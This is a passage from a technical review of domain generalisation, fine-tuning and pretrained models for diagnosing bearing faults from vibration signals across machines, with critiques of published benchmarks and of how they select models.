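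Cue v fails this condition. When v signals damage, the right probability of damage is 90% on rig A and 80% on rig B, so no single classifier is best on both. For u it is 75% on both. The exact problem is hard to solve, so Arjovsky and colleagues use a penalty instead:

Σ_e [ R_e(f) + λ (∂R_e(w·f)/∂w at w = 1)² ]

The number w multiplies the network's output. If a slightly larger or smaller w would reduce the loss on one machine, the network is not optimal there and the penalty is positive. A network that follows v and predicts 85% gives a probability that is too low on rig A and too high on rig B, so both rigs add to the penalty.

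IRM can also penalise u when the share of faults varies between source machines, even if the physics is the same. If only 2% of a machine's recordings contained a fault, the same u would indicate damage with a probability of 6% instead of 75%. Sampling the same share of faults from every source machine avoids this problem.

*Group-robust training* (group DRO) minimises the largest of the losses, max_e R_e(f). In the example, the worst error is 20% with v and 25% with u, so this method also picks v. It protects against a new machine that resembles a mixture of the source machines, but not against one outside their range. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that a large network can fit every training example, which reduces all the training losses to zero, including the worst. Group DRO helped only with unusually strong regularisation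 (limits on how closely a network can fit its training data). Accuracy on the worst group then rose by 10 to 40 percentage points, but the training data already contained those groups.

*V-REx* adds a penalty on the variance of the losses:

Σ_e R_e(f) + β Var(R_e(f))

With error rates as the losses, v gives 0.30 + 0.0025β and u gives 0.50, so u has the lower total once β exceeds 80. The method thus allows a higher error on the source machines to make the errors equal. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* that the penalty does not distinguish a badly fitted domain from a noisy one. If one rig stands beside a loud pump, V-REx may worsen the diagnosis on the quiet rigs until it is as bad as on the noisy one.

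*Meta-learning for domain generalisation* (MLDG) rehearses the move to a new machine during training. Li, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Generalize*, divide the source machines at each step into a training group with loss F and a pretend test group with loss G. They minimise

F(θ) + βG(θ − αF′(θ))

where θ stands for the weights. The second term is the test group's loss after a trial step of size α that improves the training group. For small α, the objective is approximately F + βG − αβ F′·G′, so it rewards weights at which both groups would improve in the same direction. This offers little protection against v, because relying on v reduces the error on both rigs.

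*Inter-domain mixup* trains on weighted averages of signals from different machines and averages their labels in the same proportion. Averaging photographs or features can fill gaps between domains, but averaging vibration signals recorded at two speeds does not produce the signal of an intermediate speed. A mixture of outer-ring fault recordings at 1,500 and 900 rpm has peaks at 76 and 46 Hz, whereas the same fault at 1,200 rpm would have one at 61 Hz.

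The alignment losses from unsupervised adaptation also work here. The developer applies them between source machines instead of between source and target.

### Why three or four machines constrain little

Two rigs are enough to expose v because it is the only misleading cue in the example. Real machines differ in many ways at once, and misleading cues can combine into one that looks stable. Suppose damage raises two such cues by 2 and 1 units on rig A, and by 1 and 2 units on rig B. Each cue varies between the rigs, but their sum rises by 3 on both. If the noise in the sum is also the same on both rigs, nothing in the data would lead IRM or V-REx to reject it. On a third machine, damage might lower both cues by 1 unit, and a classifier that relied on the sum would then do worse than guessing.

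Adding a third rig, on which damage raises the cues by 2 and 0, removes this solution, because no weighted sum of the two cues then rises equally on all three rigs. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) proved the general rule for linear models with normally distributed features and unlimited data. IRM finds the right classifier if there are more source domains than features whose relation to the label varies. Otherwise, some classifier that uses these unstable features satisfies IRM's condition and has a lower source error than the right classifier, so IRM selects it. Housing resonances, mounting, nearby noise and bearing fit could easily supply dozens of such features, so four rigs are far too few.

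Even counting features is not enough for deep networks, which are nonlinear. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a network that uses only the stable features when inputs are close to the training data and switches to the ERM solution elsewhere. In one version with 100 unstable features, they calculate that fewer than four training examples in a million would reveal the switch. IRM's penalty is therefore almost zero, yet on a sufficiently different machine the network behaves like one trained by ERM. They extend the results to V-REx and similar penalties. These proofs establish that bad solutions exist but do not show how often training finds one.

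Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) showed in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the practical form of IRM can miss invariances in very simple problems and do worse than ERM on new domains. This form is also very sensitive to which samples happen to be in the training set.

A different calculation leads to a similar conclusion about numbers. Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, treat machines as random draws from a population of machines. With n source machines and m examples from each, they bound the average loss on new machines by the source loss, two terms for the flexibility of the model, and

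3√(ln(2/δ)/2mn) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/2n)

The bound holds with confidence 1 − 2δ for losses between 0 and 1. At 90% confidence and with four machines, the last term alone is 2.0, which exceeds the maximum loss, so the bound guarantees nothing useful. Reducing that term to 0.1 would take about 1,660 machines. Real networks often do much better than bounds of this kind guarantee. In the formula, though, recording each machine for longer reduces only the terms that contain m.

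### DomainBed

By 2020, researchers had published dozens of domain generalisation methods, tested on different datasets with different networks and tuning. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine of them, including ERM, under the same conditions, using software called DomainBed that covered seven image datasets. For each dataset, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz hid one domain, trained on the others, and tried 20 random combinations of settings per method. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

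They also compared three ways of choosing the settings. The first uses held-out examples from the source domains. The second leaves out each source domain in turn and averages the accuracy on the domains left out. The third uses labels from the test domain. The table gives average accuracy over the seven datasets, in per cent.

| Method | Held-out source examples | Held-out source domains | Test-domain labels |
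|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | 65.5 | 61.8 | 68.4 |
| Mixup | 67.1 | 63.6 | 69.0 |
| MLDG | 66.8 | 64.2 | 69.1 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| MMD | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |
| DANN | 66.4 | 61.2 | 68.2 |
| Class-conditional DANN | 66.1 | 61.1 | 68.7 |

No method beat ERM by as much as one point under any of the three rules. ERM also scored higher than the best published result on all four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared them. They suspect that this came from a larger network, stronger augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) and careful tuning. Many earlier methods had probably beaten a weak version of ERM.

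One of the datasets, Coloured MNIST, consists of handwritten digits. In some domains their colour predicts the label better than their shape does, but in another the relation between colour and label reverses. This is the same structure as in the example with u and v, and Arjovsky and colleagues designed the dataset to show the benefit of IRM. When settings were chosen using source examples, IRM scored 51.8% and ERM 52.0%. When they were chosen using test labels, IRM scored 70.2% and ERM 58.5%. IRM can therefore find the stable cue, but a developer without target labels would not have known which settings to use.

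Terra Incognita contains wildlife photographs from fixed cameras, and each domain is a different location. Of the seven datasets, it is the closest to moving a diagnostic model to another machine. The best method, MMD, scored 2.1 points above ERM's 47.2%, with a standard error of 1.4 points. Choosing ERM's settings with test labels instead of source examples raised its score by 5.5 points, so model selection mattered more than the training objective.

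### Replies to DomainBed

Li, Gouk and Hospedales accept that ERM is hard to beat but dispute how to tune it. They argue that the competing methods mostly regularise in different ways, and that a model needs more regularisation to handle a new domain than to handle new examples from a known one. Tuning on held-out source examples would then select networks that fit the source too closely. In tests with linear classifiers on fixed pretrained features, where they could control the fit precisely, tuning on whole held-out domains gave better results than tuning on held-out examples.

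DomainBed appeared to show the opposite, since ERM lost 3.2 points when whole domains were held out for model selection, but most of that loss came from Coloured MNIST. That dataset has only three domains, so using one for testing and another for selection leaves one for training. Without it, ERM's loss is 0.8 points. Holding out a domain for selection is therefore reasonable only when enough others remain for training.

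*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (Sener and Koltun, 2023) offers another explanation for ERM's strength. In published results on WILDS, a benchmark of shifts that occur in real use, CORAL lost less accuracy than ERM between source and target on seven of nine problems, but ERM had the higher target accuracy on seven. CORAL's penalty had narrowed the gap partly by making the network less accurate on the source. Sener and Koltun therefore let the penalty affect training only as far as the network can still reach a minimum of the source loss. They report improvements for CORAL, V-REx and a third method. They also say that their approach does not suit problems where the network must give up source accuracy to do well elsewhere. The example with u and v is such a problem, and so is a rig where a bearing's signature predicts the label better than the fault does.

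Developers can also keep ERM's objective and change other parts of training, for example by starting from a stronger pretrained model or by averaging a network's weights over many training steps. These two methods do not need domain labels, but developers must still choose settings without target data.

### What machinery papers have held out

Zhao, Zio and Shen (2024) brought this kind of comparison to machinery in *Domain generalization for cross-domain fault diagnosis*. They ran existing methods on eight public datasets and two of their own, and released the code. It is unclear from the abstract which method performed best or whether the tests held out whole machines. Other teams have since used the code to compare their own methods, so its default splits and settings may affect many later results.

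*Integrating Frequency Guidance into Multi-source Domain Generalization for Bearing Fault Diagnosis*, by one of those teams (Tu, Ma and colleagues, 2025), reports very large gains. It proposes FARNet, which creates new training signals by moving the amplitudes and phases of one source domain towards those of another. The team trained it on two domains and tested it on a third, using three pit sizes from CWRU and, separately, three speeds from their own rig with cracked rotors. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the three test domains. DARM, IEDGNet and CCDG are earlier methods designed for machine faults.

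| Method | CWRU, new pit size | Cracked rotor, new speed |
|---|---|---|
| ERM (ResNet18) | 57.9 | 55.3 |
| DARM | 54.5 | 51.9 |
| IEDGNet | 61.1 | 52.5 |
| CCDG | 64.7 | 55.8 |
| MMD | 61.5 | 73.6 |
| FARNet | 84.0 | 82.2 |

Neither test involved a new machine. The damaged CWRU bearings changed with pit size, but the load was always 3 horsepower. CWRU also has only one pair of healthy bearings, so the healthy signals in training and testing almost certainly came from the same bearing. Tu and colleagues set two of FARNet's parameters to the values that gave its highest reported accuracy, and they describe neither separate validation data nor a similar search for ERM. Target labels may therefore have helped FARNet but not its competitors.

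The weak ERM baseline is another reason for caution. On the smallest CWRU pits, ERM scored 65% and FARNet 99.7%. Nagaswetha and Pathak's ordinary CNN scored 1.00 on the smallest pits after training on the two larger sizes, without any method for domain generalisation. Their inputs and classes differed, so the results are not directly comparable, but better preprocessing might have closed much of the gap between ERM and FARNet. On the middle size, FARNet reached only 53%, and Nagaswetha and Pathak's networks also had trouble.

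The three earlier machinery methods did little better than ERM in this table, and two of them did worse on the rotor. Tu and colleagues may not have tuned them well. If they did not, comparisons in other papers may be unreliable for the same reason, since the baseline is usually someone else's method.

Ren, Gan and Yu (2026), in *Domain-Aware Hierarchical Contrastive Learning for Semi-Supervised Generalization Fault Diagnosis*, studied a harder case in which one source domain has labels and two have none. They compared their method, DAHCL, with five earlier ones on CWRU, Paderborn and a slowly turning slewing bearing, adding artificial noise to every signal. The domains are again different loads and speeds on one rig. For Paderborn, as in the 2019 comparison of alignment methods, the task was to recognise which of 13 known bearings had produced a recording.

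At the lower noise level, DAHCL scored 69.9% on Paderborn against 68.3% for the next best method, and it came second on CWRU. When the noise was as strong as the signal, it led by 3.0 points on Paderborn. Ren and colleagues averaged five runs but do not report the spread, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. They do not compare DAHCL with plain ERM, and they chose the settings from "preliminary experiments and empirical experience", which leaves open whether they used target labels. DAHCL also uses unlabelled target recordings during testing to pick one of its internal classifiers, although this added only 1.2 points on Paderborn.

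The short windows are another reason for doubt. Each has 1,024 samples, or about 20 milliseconds for the slewing bearing, which turns a quarter of a degree in that time at 2 rpm. Such a window can hardly capture rollers passing over a defect, so the network may have relied on the general character of each recording.

*A Bidirectional Structure Constraint framework for Domain Generalization in Intelligent Fault Diagnosis* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also reports a significant improvement. The result comes from a single collection of data, from Shandong University of Science and Technology, so it is weak evidence about machines elsewhere.

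*A Time-Frequency-Condition Multimodal Fusion Foundation Model for Universal Rotating-Machinery Fault Diagnosis* and *FreqCondNorm*, the two studies from the first section that did move to other datasets, mostly reported much lower accuracy. The gains reported above don't show that a special training objective would have improved these two studies' results.

### Leave-one-machine-out selection

A developer with several source machines can rehearse the move to a new one. Suppose there are six machines and 20 candidate settings.

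1. Set one machine aside as the final test. All its bearings, loads and sensors go with it.
2. For each candidate setting, train on four of the remaining five machines and test on the fifth. Repeat until each of the five has been left out once, and average the scores.
3. Retrain with the best setting on all five machines.
4. Test this network once on the machine from the first step.
5. Repeat the procedure with each of the six machines as the final test.

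This takes 606 training runs. The score from the second step is too optimistic as a final result because it is the best of 20, so the separate test machine is necessary. The same held-out predictions can also set the alarm threshold. ERM should go through the same search as any method said to beat it.

The number of machines still limits the precision of the result. If accuracy varies between machines with a standard deviation of 10 points, an average over five machines has a standard error of about 4.5 points, much larger than most differences in DomainBed. Comparing two settings machine by machine helps, because a difficult machine usually lowers both scores. The worst machine's score is also worth checking, since an average of 85% can include a machine on which the detector fails completely.

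The procedure assumes that the new machine resembles the source machines about as much as they resemble each other. Results from six laboratory rigs with the same sensor are a poor guide to performance on a factory pump. With only two or three source machines, holding one out leaves one or two for training, and the setting that works best in that trial may regularise too strongly for the final network, which trains on all of them.

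### Training on a single source machine

Many developers have only one rig. *Deep Learning Algorithms for Rotating Machinery Intelligent Diagnosis* (2020) trained networks on one Paderborn operating condition and tested them on another, and most did badly even though the change was modest. Developers with one rig can't compare machines to find out which cues are stable, so they have to supply this knowledge themselves, usually through augmentation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe augmentation as a way of removing features. If the developer randomly varies something that does not affect the label, the network learns not to rely on it.

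The signal model described earlier suggests what to vary in vibration training data. Multiplying each spectrum by a random smooth curve imitates a different housing, mounting or sensor. Adding recorded factory noise imitates different surroundings, and random scaling removes the dependence on overall signal strength. Each of these changes can also remove evidence of a fault. For example, a curve that suppresses the frequency band in which the housing rings may hide the fault completely, while the recording is still labelled "damaged".

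Changing the speed artificially is harder. Slowing a 1,500 rpm recording in software to imitate 900 rpm correctly moves the outer-ring peak from 76 to 46 Hz. But it also moves a 3 kHz resonance to 1.8 kHz, while the real housing would still ring at 3 kHz. Large changes can also contradict the labels. For example, speeding up a Paderborn recording by 62% moves the outer-ring peak to where the inner-ring peak was. Order tracking of the envelope is safer when the speed is known.

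Augmentation cannot add another bearing or a new shape of damage to the training data. If all the outer-ring recordings come from one bearing, every altered copy is still a recording of the same pit. A simulator can also vary the damage, and randomising a simulator's parameters is a standard method in robotics.

Model selection is also harder with only one machine. The developer can hold out bearings and operating conditions, and can reserve one kind of alteration for validation as a stand-in for a new domain. For example, the developer could train a network with random noise and scaling, then validate it with random filters. This tests whether robustness to one kind of change carries over to another, but the developer chose both kinds, and the factory may differ in a way that neither covers.

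## Fine-tuning and pretrained models with few target labels

When a bearing fails on the target machine, a technician removes it and identifies the damage, which gives the engineer a handful of labelled recordings. Most adaptation methods instead need a large unlabelled collection that includes every fault. Xia, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-Directional Digital Twin Prototype Anchoring*, consider the handful of labelled recordings more realistic. Operators can often capture and label only a few samples before they shut the machine down.

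To fine-tune an existing network on these labels, the engineer has to decide which weights to change.

### Which weights to retrain

A network can be written as f(x) = v · g(x), where g computes the features and the last layer v turns them into a diagnosis.

| Strategy | Weights that change | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer only (linear probing) | v | Features that miss a fault on the target machine stay as they are |
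| Full fine-tuning | All | Useful features may change for the worse |
| Last layer first, then everything (LP-FT) | v, then all | Two rounds of training, each with its own settings |
| Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) | A small set of added weights | The added weights may be too few for a large shift |

LoRA leaves each original weight matrix W₀ fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer uses

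W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ is a d by k matrix, B has r columns and A has r rows, training adjusts r(d + k) numbers instead of dk. For a 3,072 by 3,072 matrix and r = 8, that is 49,152 numbers instead of 9.4 million.

### How full fine-tuning can distort features

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, explained one way full fine-tuning goes wrong. For example, suppose a model has two inputs, x₁ and x₂. The pretrained feature is x₁ + x₂ and the correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂, so the last layer only has to multiply the feature by 2. In all the labelled examples x₂ is zero, perhaps because they come from a speed at which the part of the spectrum x₂ measures is quiet.

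Training only the last layer gives v = 2, which makes the network correct for any x₂. Full fine-tuning also changes the feature b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, where b₁ and b₂ both start at 1. The gradient for b₂ is proportional to x₂, which is zero in every labelled example, so b₂ stays at 1. If v starts at zero and the steps are very small, v² − b₁² keeps its initial value of −1, and training stops when vb₁ = 2, so v = 1.25 and b₁ = 1.60. The network then computes 2x₁ + 1.25x₂, which is correct on every labelled example, but the coefficient of x₂ is more than a third too low.

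LP-FT avoids this because its second round starts from v = 2, where the error is already zero and nothing needs to change. In real networks some error remains, but Kumar and colleagues found that features changed 10 to 100 times less with LP-FT than with full fine-tuning.

"Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution" compared the strategies on ten image benchmarks. On new images from the same distribution as the labelled ones, full fine-tuning averaged 85% accuracy and last-layer training 83%. On shifted images, full fine-tuning fell to 59% and last-layer training to 66%. LP-FT, which trains the last layer first and then fine-tunes the whole network, beat full fine-tuning by 1 point on same-distribution images and by 10 points on shifted ones. Full fine-tuning did better than last-layer training when the pretrained features were poorer or the shift was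 small.

Newer results on training only the last layer conflict. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) took a network pretrained on 14 million photographs, fine-tuned it on one style of image from the DomainNet collection, and tested it on the other styles. Of seven strategies, last-layer training was the worst, at 61%, and full fine-tuning was the best, at 73%. The other five, including LoRA, came close to full fine-tuning. These are the best scores reached at any point in training, so someone without labels from the test styles should expect lower ones. *LARGO* (2025) reports a wider gap between full fine-tuning (33.4%) and LoRA (30.3%) for a smaller network on DomainNet.

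DomainNet was also one of the ten benchmarks used in 2022, so the choice of data can't explain the whole disagreement. The pretrained networks also differed, and last-layer training depends entirely on the quality of their features. All these studies had far more labels than a maintenance team would have. If a machine's few labels come from one speed but it will run at several, training the last layer first is a precaution that takes little extra work.

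### Fine-tuning compared with unsupervised adaptation

A few labels may help more than thousands of unlabelled recordings. *Few-shot Fine-tuning is All You Need for Source-free Domain Adaptation* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2023) tested this on photographs with three source-free unsupervised methods. The table gives accuracy in per cent on three collections. The first row shows how much the class shares differ between source and target, with zero for identical shares.

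| | Office31 | VLCS | Terra Incognita |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in class shares | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| No adaptation | 77.6 | 56.7 | 29.2 |
| SHOT | 87.8 | 65.6 | 25.7 |
| CoWA-JMDS | 90.2 | 72.3 | 28.6 |
| AaD | 88.7 | 56.4 | 22.6 |

All three methods improved results on Office31 and worsened them on Terra Incognita, the wildlife photographs from fixed cameras. The collections differ in other ways too, but the pattern fits the earlier argument about alignment and label shift. The unsupervised methods were also sensitive to the learning rate, which a user would have to choose without labels. A bad choice lowered AaD's score by up to 51 points on Office31.

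Fine-tuning with one or three labelled images per class did about as well as these methods under standard conditions, and better when the target data had unknown classes or different class proportions. LP-FT improved the results further. Three images per class can still add up to a lot of labelling. OfficeHome, one of the main collections, has 65 classes and so needed 195 labelled images.

With few target labels, Lee and colleagues saw little overfitting when they started from a network trained on the same classes in the source domain, but networks pretrained only on general photographs overfitted badly. If the same holds for machines, an engineer with few labels should start from a model already trained to diagnose the same faults in a simulation or on another machine.

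Li and Wu (2025), in *Asymmetric Co-Training for Source-Free Few-Shot Domain Adaptation*, also report that adapting with a few labels beats unsupervised methods on four image benchmarks. They kept no separate validation set, so test labels may have influenced their settings.

An older comparison, *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in the Absence of Source Data* (2020), found the opposite. Its unsupervised method beat full fine-tuning until about 1,000 labels were available, and last-layer training until about 4,000. That method had unlabelled images from 70% of the target domain. If a shift changes every class in the same way, unlabelled data may be enough to learn it, and a few labels may add little. None of these comparisons used data from machines.

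### A bearing benchmark with 5 to 20 labels

In *Few-Shot Bearing Fault Diagnosis under Joint Fault-Severity and Load Shift*, Alsafari and Yafoz (2026) adapted six kinds of network with 5, 10 or 20 labelled target samples and kept separate samples for validation and testing. In the CWRU dataset, both the size of the damage and the load changed between source and target. In the Paderborn dataset, the change was from artificial to real damage.

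Besides macro-F1, Alsafari and Yafoz report Cohen's kappa, which corrects accuracy for lucky guesses:

κ = (p − e) / (1 − e)

where p is the accuracy and e is the accuracy expected by chance. These are the best results with five labels:

| Target | Result with 5 labels |
|---|---|
| CWRU, the harder of the targets | Macro-F1 0.860, κ 0.818 |
| Paderborn, real inner-ring damage | Macro-F1 0.443 |
| Paderborn, real outer-ring damage | κ below 0.06 for all six networks |

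With four equally common classes, a κ of 0.818 means an accuracy of about 86%, and a κ below 0.06 is barely better than guessing. A small capsule network with 18,624 weights won 15 of 18 CWRU comparisons. It represents each class by a vector whose length acts as a confidence score. With 10 or 20 labels, it also led on every Paderborn target. It beat Deep CORAL, which uses an alignment loss, so alignment gave no advantage here once some labels were available.

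The CWRU result probably still overstates how well the networks work. CWRU has one bearing per fault type and pit size at each end of the motor, so the labelled and test samples of a given fault probably come from the same damaged bearing. In a factory, that bearing would be replaced, and the network would have to diagnose faults in the new one.

### How much fifteen labels can show

Labels also have to serve as a test, and a small test is very imprecise. Suppose a model gets 12 of 15 target recordings right. The usual margin of 1.96 standard errors gives 60 to 100%, but that formula is unreliable for so few examples. The Wilson interval is better:

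[ p + z²/2n ± z√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

If a model classifies 12 of 15 test samples correctly (80%), the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from 55% to 93%. The model could be anywhere from little better than guessing between two classes to excellent.

Even this assumes 15 separate recordings, preferably from different bearings. If the engineer cut five windows from each of three recordings, and errors within a recording had a correlation of 0.5, correcting for clustering would leave 15 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 5 independent examples. Four out of five right gives an interval of 38 to 96%. An engineer would need roughly 250 independent recordings to measure an accuracy of 80% to within about 5 points either way.

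Choosing among settings makes this problem worse. If 20 settings all had a true accuracy of 80% and their errors were independent, there would be a 51% chance that at least one got all 15 recordings right. This may be why 15 target labels led to a worse choice of settings for CDAN than no labels did in the tests by Ragab and colleagues.

Recordings used for fine-tuning cannot also be used for testing. Cross-validation reduces this problem. The engineer fine-tunes on all bearings but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each bearing. This is impossible when the labels come from only one damaged bearing.

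### Models pretrained on sound or general time series

A better pretrained model could reduce the number of labels needed for fine-tuning. In *FISHER*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) pretrained a model for machine signals on 17,000 hours of audio and music, without collecting any machine recordings for the purpose. A "student" network receives a fifth of a spectrogram and learns to reproduce the features that a "teacher" computes from all of it. The teacher is a running average of earlier versions of the student, so pretraining requires no labels.

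FISHER cuts the spectrogram into bands of fixed width in hertz and processes each band with the same network. A higher sampling rate adds bands, so a 3 kHz resonance stays in the same place, whereas it moved in Knap and colleagues' sampling-rate test. Each spectrum covers 25 milliseconds, so its bins are 40 Hz wide. The inner- and outer-ring fault frequencies of the Paderborn bearing at 1,500 rpm are only 47 Hz apart, so the model may rely more on the character of the ringing than on how often the shocks occur.

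The team tested FISHER on 19 datasets without any fine-tuning. To diagnose a fault, software finds the five labelled recordings with the most similar features and takes a vote. With at least half of the data as labelled examples, the largest version averaged 63.3% over 13 fault datasets. With few labels per class it did much worse:

| Labels per class | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
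| FISHER, average accuracy (%) | 28.5 | 32.1 | 34.9 | 37.1 | 39.0 |
| CED-base, a general audio model (%) | 29.2 | 31.9 | 33.7 | 35.1 | 36.2 |

The datasets have between 3 and 11 classes, so these scores are above chance but far from useful. Fine-tuning might raise them.

When Fan and colleagues added 4,500 hours of recordings from pumps, turbines and other machines to the audio and music training data, the average score fell. They think machine signals are too steady to teach a model much. Time-MoE and Sundial, general time-series models that learn to forecast a series, scored 49.0 and 50.3 overall, against FISHER's 62.2. But on the Paderborn vibration data, two models trained on ordinary audio or music scored 78.6%, above FISHER's 74.9%.

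FISHER was pretrained on audio and music, so its pretraining data are unlikely to include near-copies of vibration recordings from test rigs. The split between labelled examples and test data is less effective at preventing overlap. Fan and colleagues found that random splits gave scores over 99%, so they kept all segments from one channel of a recording on the same side of the split. Two sensors that recorded the same bearing at the same moment could still end up on opposite sides. For Paderborn, they split by operating condition, so the same bearings appeared on both sides.

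*Data-Efficient Motor Condition Monitoring with Time Series Foundation Models* (Li, Liao and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher scores for Mantis, one of the feature extractors from the tests of source-free adaptation. The task was to recognise short circuits in the windings of three motors from current and vibration. With 1% of the training data, a simple classifier scored 84% on Mantis features, 41% on features from MOMENT, another general model, and 40% on raw signals. Fine-tuning Mantis raised its score to 90%. LoRA did about as well as full fine-tuning for MOMENT when data were scarce.

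The 1% still came to roughly 2,000 labelled samples. The task has 45 classes from 48 recordings, so nearly every class is a single recording. The team split the samples at random, so a model could succeed by recognising the recording. The result shows that Mantis separates recordings well, but it is weak evidence that Mantis can diagnose another motor.

### A model pretrained on ten bearing datasets

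*A Time-Frequency-Condition Multimodal Fusion Foundation Model for Universal Rotating-Machinery Fault Diagnosis*, by contrast, pretrains a model called TFC-MMFD on bearing data alone, with only about 35,000 samples from ten datasets. The model combines the vibration signal with spectrogram images, summary statistics and a description of the bearing, speed and load. A language model with 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned with LoRA, processes these inputs, and TFC-MMFD matches the output with text descriptions of the faults.

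Accuracy was 99.4% on a random split of the pooled data, but this is weak evidence because the same bearings were probably in both the training and test sets. The more informative tests left out one operating condition at a time, and accuracy exceeded 80% in 17 of 26. The paper concludes that the model works for conditions between those it was trained on but fails outside that range, especially at high speeds and loads.

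Some results fit that rule. On Paderborn, the model scored 65% at 900 rpm, with only 1,500 rpm left in that dataset's training data, and 89 to 94% when it had to cope with a new load instead. On JNU, it scored 67% at the highest speed and 82% at the middle one. Other results contradict it:

- On HUST, which covers shaft speeds from 20 to 80 Hz, accuracy was 88% at 20 Hz, the edge of the range, but 57% at 40 Hz and 63% at 65 Hz. The paper calls 65 Hz the highest speed, although its own list of conditions goes up to 80.
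- On XJTU, the middle speed and load gave 54%, the worst of the three conditions. Each condition in that dataset has its own bearings, so this test also changed the bearings.
- On MFPT, the model scored 54% at a load of 270 pounds, which lies between two loads in the training data. The MFPT team made all its healthy recordings at 270 pounds, so leaving out this load also removed every healthy MFPT example.

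Distance from the training conditions therefore explains only part of the failures. Leaving a condition out of training can also remove some bearings and classes, and which ones it removes seems to matter at least as much.

TFC-MMFD's advantage over older methods appears mainly when the shaft speed changes. On Paderborn at 900 rpm, it scored 65%, against 39% for the best of eight other methods and 32% for ordinary training. On one of the 1,500 rpm settings, ordinary training scored 99% and TFC-MMFD 94%. TFC-MMFD receives the shaft speed and the bearing's calculated fault frequencies as inputs, and its ten datasets contain many speeds, so it could learn how fault peaks move. Learning this may matter more than the size of the model.

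The developers also tried extra fine-tuning on the remaining conditions of the target dataset. Accuracy rose in nine of the 26 tests, fell in nine and stayed the same in eight. The largest gain was from 82 to 96%, at the middle JNU speed. The largest loss was from 54 to 39%, on MFPT at 270 pounds. On HUST at 20 Hz, accuracy fell from 88 to 81%. The developers suspect overfitting. Kumar and colleagues' explanation may also apply, since the model was trained further on nearby conditions and then tested on a different one.

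To test performance on new machines, the developers held out a whole dataset, then fine-tuned on a few labelled samples from it. The table gives accuracy in per cent. "3 labels" means three samples per class from each of up to two operating conditions, and "5 labels" means five samples per class from each of up to three conditions.

| New dataset | No labels | 3 labels | 5 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
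| CWRU | 33 | 63 | 69 |
| Paderborn | 41 | 59 | 82 |
| JNU | 48 | 88 | 99 |
| MFPT | 48 | 84 | 100 |
| MAFAULDA | 42 | 53 | 60 |
| XJTU | 20 | 79 | 96 |
| IMS | 44 | 68 | 75 |
| HUST | 28 | 47 | 57 |
| SQV | 63 | 72 | 99 |
| SDUST | 31 | 62 | 66 |

A few labels helped on every dataset. The gain from three to five labels usually reflects both more labels and more operating conditions, but IMS and SQV have only one condition each, so their gains came from the extra labels alone. Coverage of operating conditions also matters. The paper attributes the weak results on MAFAULDA and HUST to their many conditions, at most three of which had labels.

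Without labels, the model could at least tell healthy signals from faulty ones on new machines, with accuracies of 63 to 91% and an average of 73%, which the paper describes as encouraging. But about 71% of the samples in the pooled test data are faulty, so a detector that always raised an alarm might do nearly as well. Fine-tuning did not always improve the accuracy. On SQV, three labels per class lowered it from 86 to 75%, and five raised it to 99%.

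*YOTOnet* (2026) reports an even larger effect of target labels. Its average F1 on unseen datasets was 0.53 after training on one dataset, 0.705 after training on four, and 0.99 after LoRA fine-tuning on 256 labelled target samples. A few hundred samples can easily cover every bearing in a public dataset.

The same problem affects the table above. TFC-MMFD was pretrained without the new dataset, but it was tested on whatever samples remained after the labelled ones were drawn. The two sets were not separated by bearing or recording, so the fine-tuning data could contain near-copies of the test data. The 96% on XJTU is best read as accuracy on bearings that have already been partly labelled.

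Pretraining data sometimes include the dataset used for testing. The TFC-MMFD developers compared their model with UniFault, which another team had pretrained on about 9 billion data points from ten bearing datasets. On the Paderborn dataset, UniFault scored 77% with 100 labelled samples, while TFC-MMFD scored 82% with 45. UniFault's pretraining data included Paderborn, so its 77% doesn't measure how well it works on an unfamiliar machine. An engineer can avoid this problem by testing on recordings made after the model's release, from bearings not used for fine-tuning.

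## Fault classifiers trained on simulated signals

Fine-tuning needs data from real faults, which engineers can get only by waiting for bearings to fail or by damaging them on purpose. A simulator can produce labelled signals for many kinds of fault at any running speed, often within seconds. But these signals differ from real ones wherever the simulator is inaccurate, and a network trained on them may learn the simulator's errors along with the signs of damage.

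### From a single mass to a finite-element model

The simplest simulators treat the bearing and its support as one mass m on a spring of stiffness k with a damper c. Each time a ball strikes the pit, it gives the mass an impulse J, and the mass then moves as

x(t) = (J / mω_d) e^(−ζω_n t) sin(ω_d t)

Here ω_n = √(k/m) is the natural frequency, ζ = c / (2√(mk)) is the damping ratio, and ω_d = ω_n√(1 − ζ²) is the frequency at which the damped mass vibrates. Software repeats this response at the bearing's calculated fault frequency. *A Study on the Use of Simulation Data for Data-Driven Fault Diagnosis* (Braig, Mauthe and Zeiler, 2025) used this model and added random slip, small speed changes and noise. In the earlier signal model, the timing of the shocks in s is nearly right, but h has only one resonance and w is invented.

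Models with contact mechanics also calculate how strong each shock is. They usually give the rings separate masses and use Hertz's law for the force between a ball and a ring:

F = K δ^(3/2)

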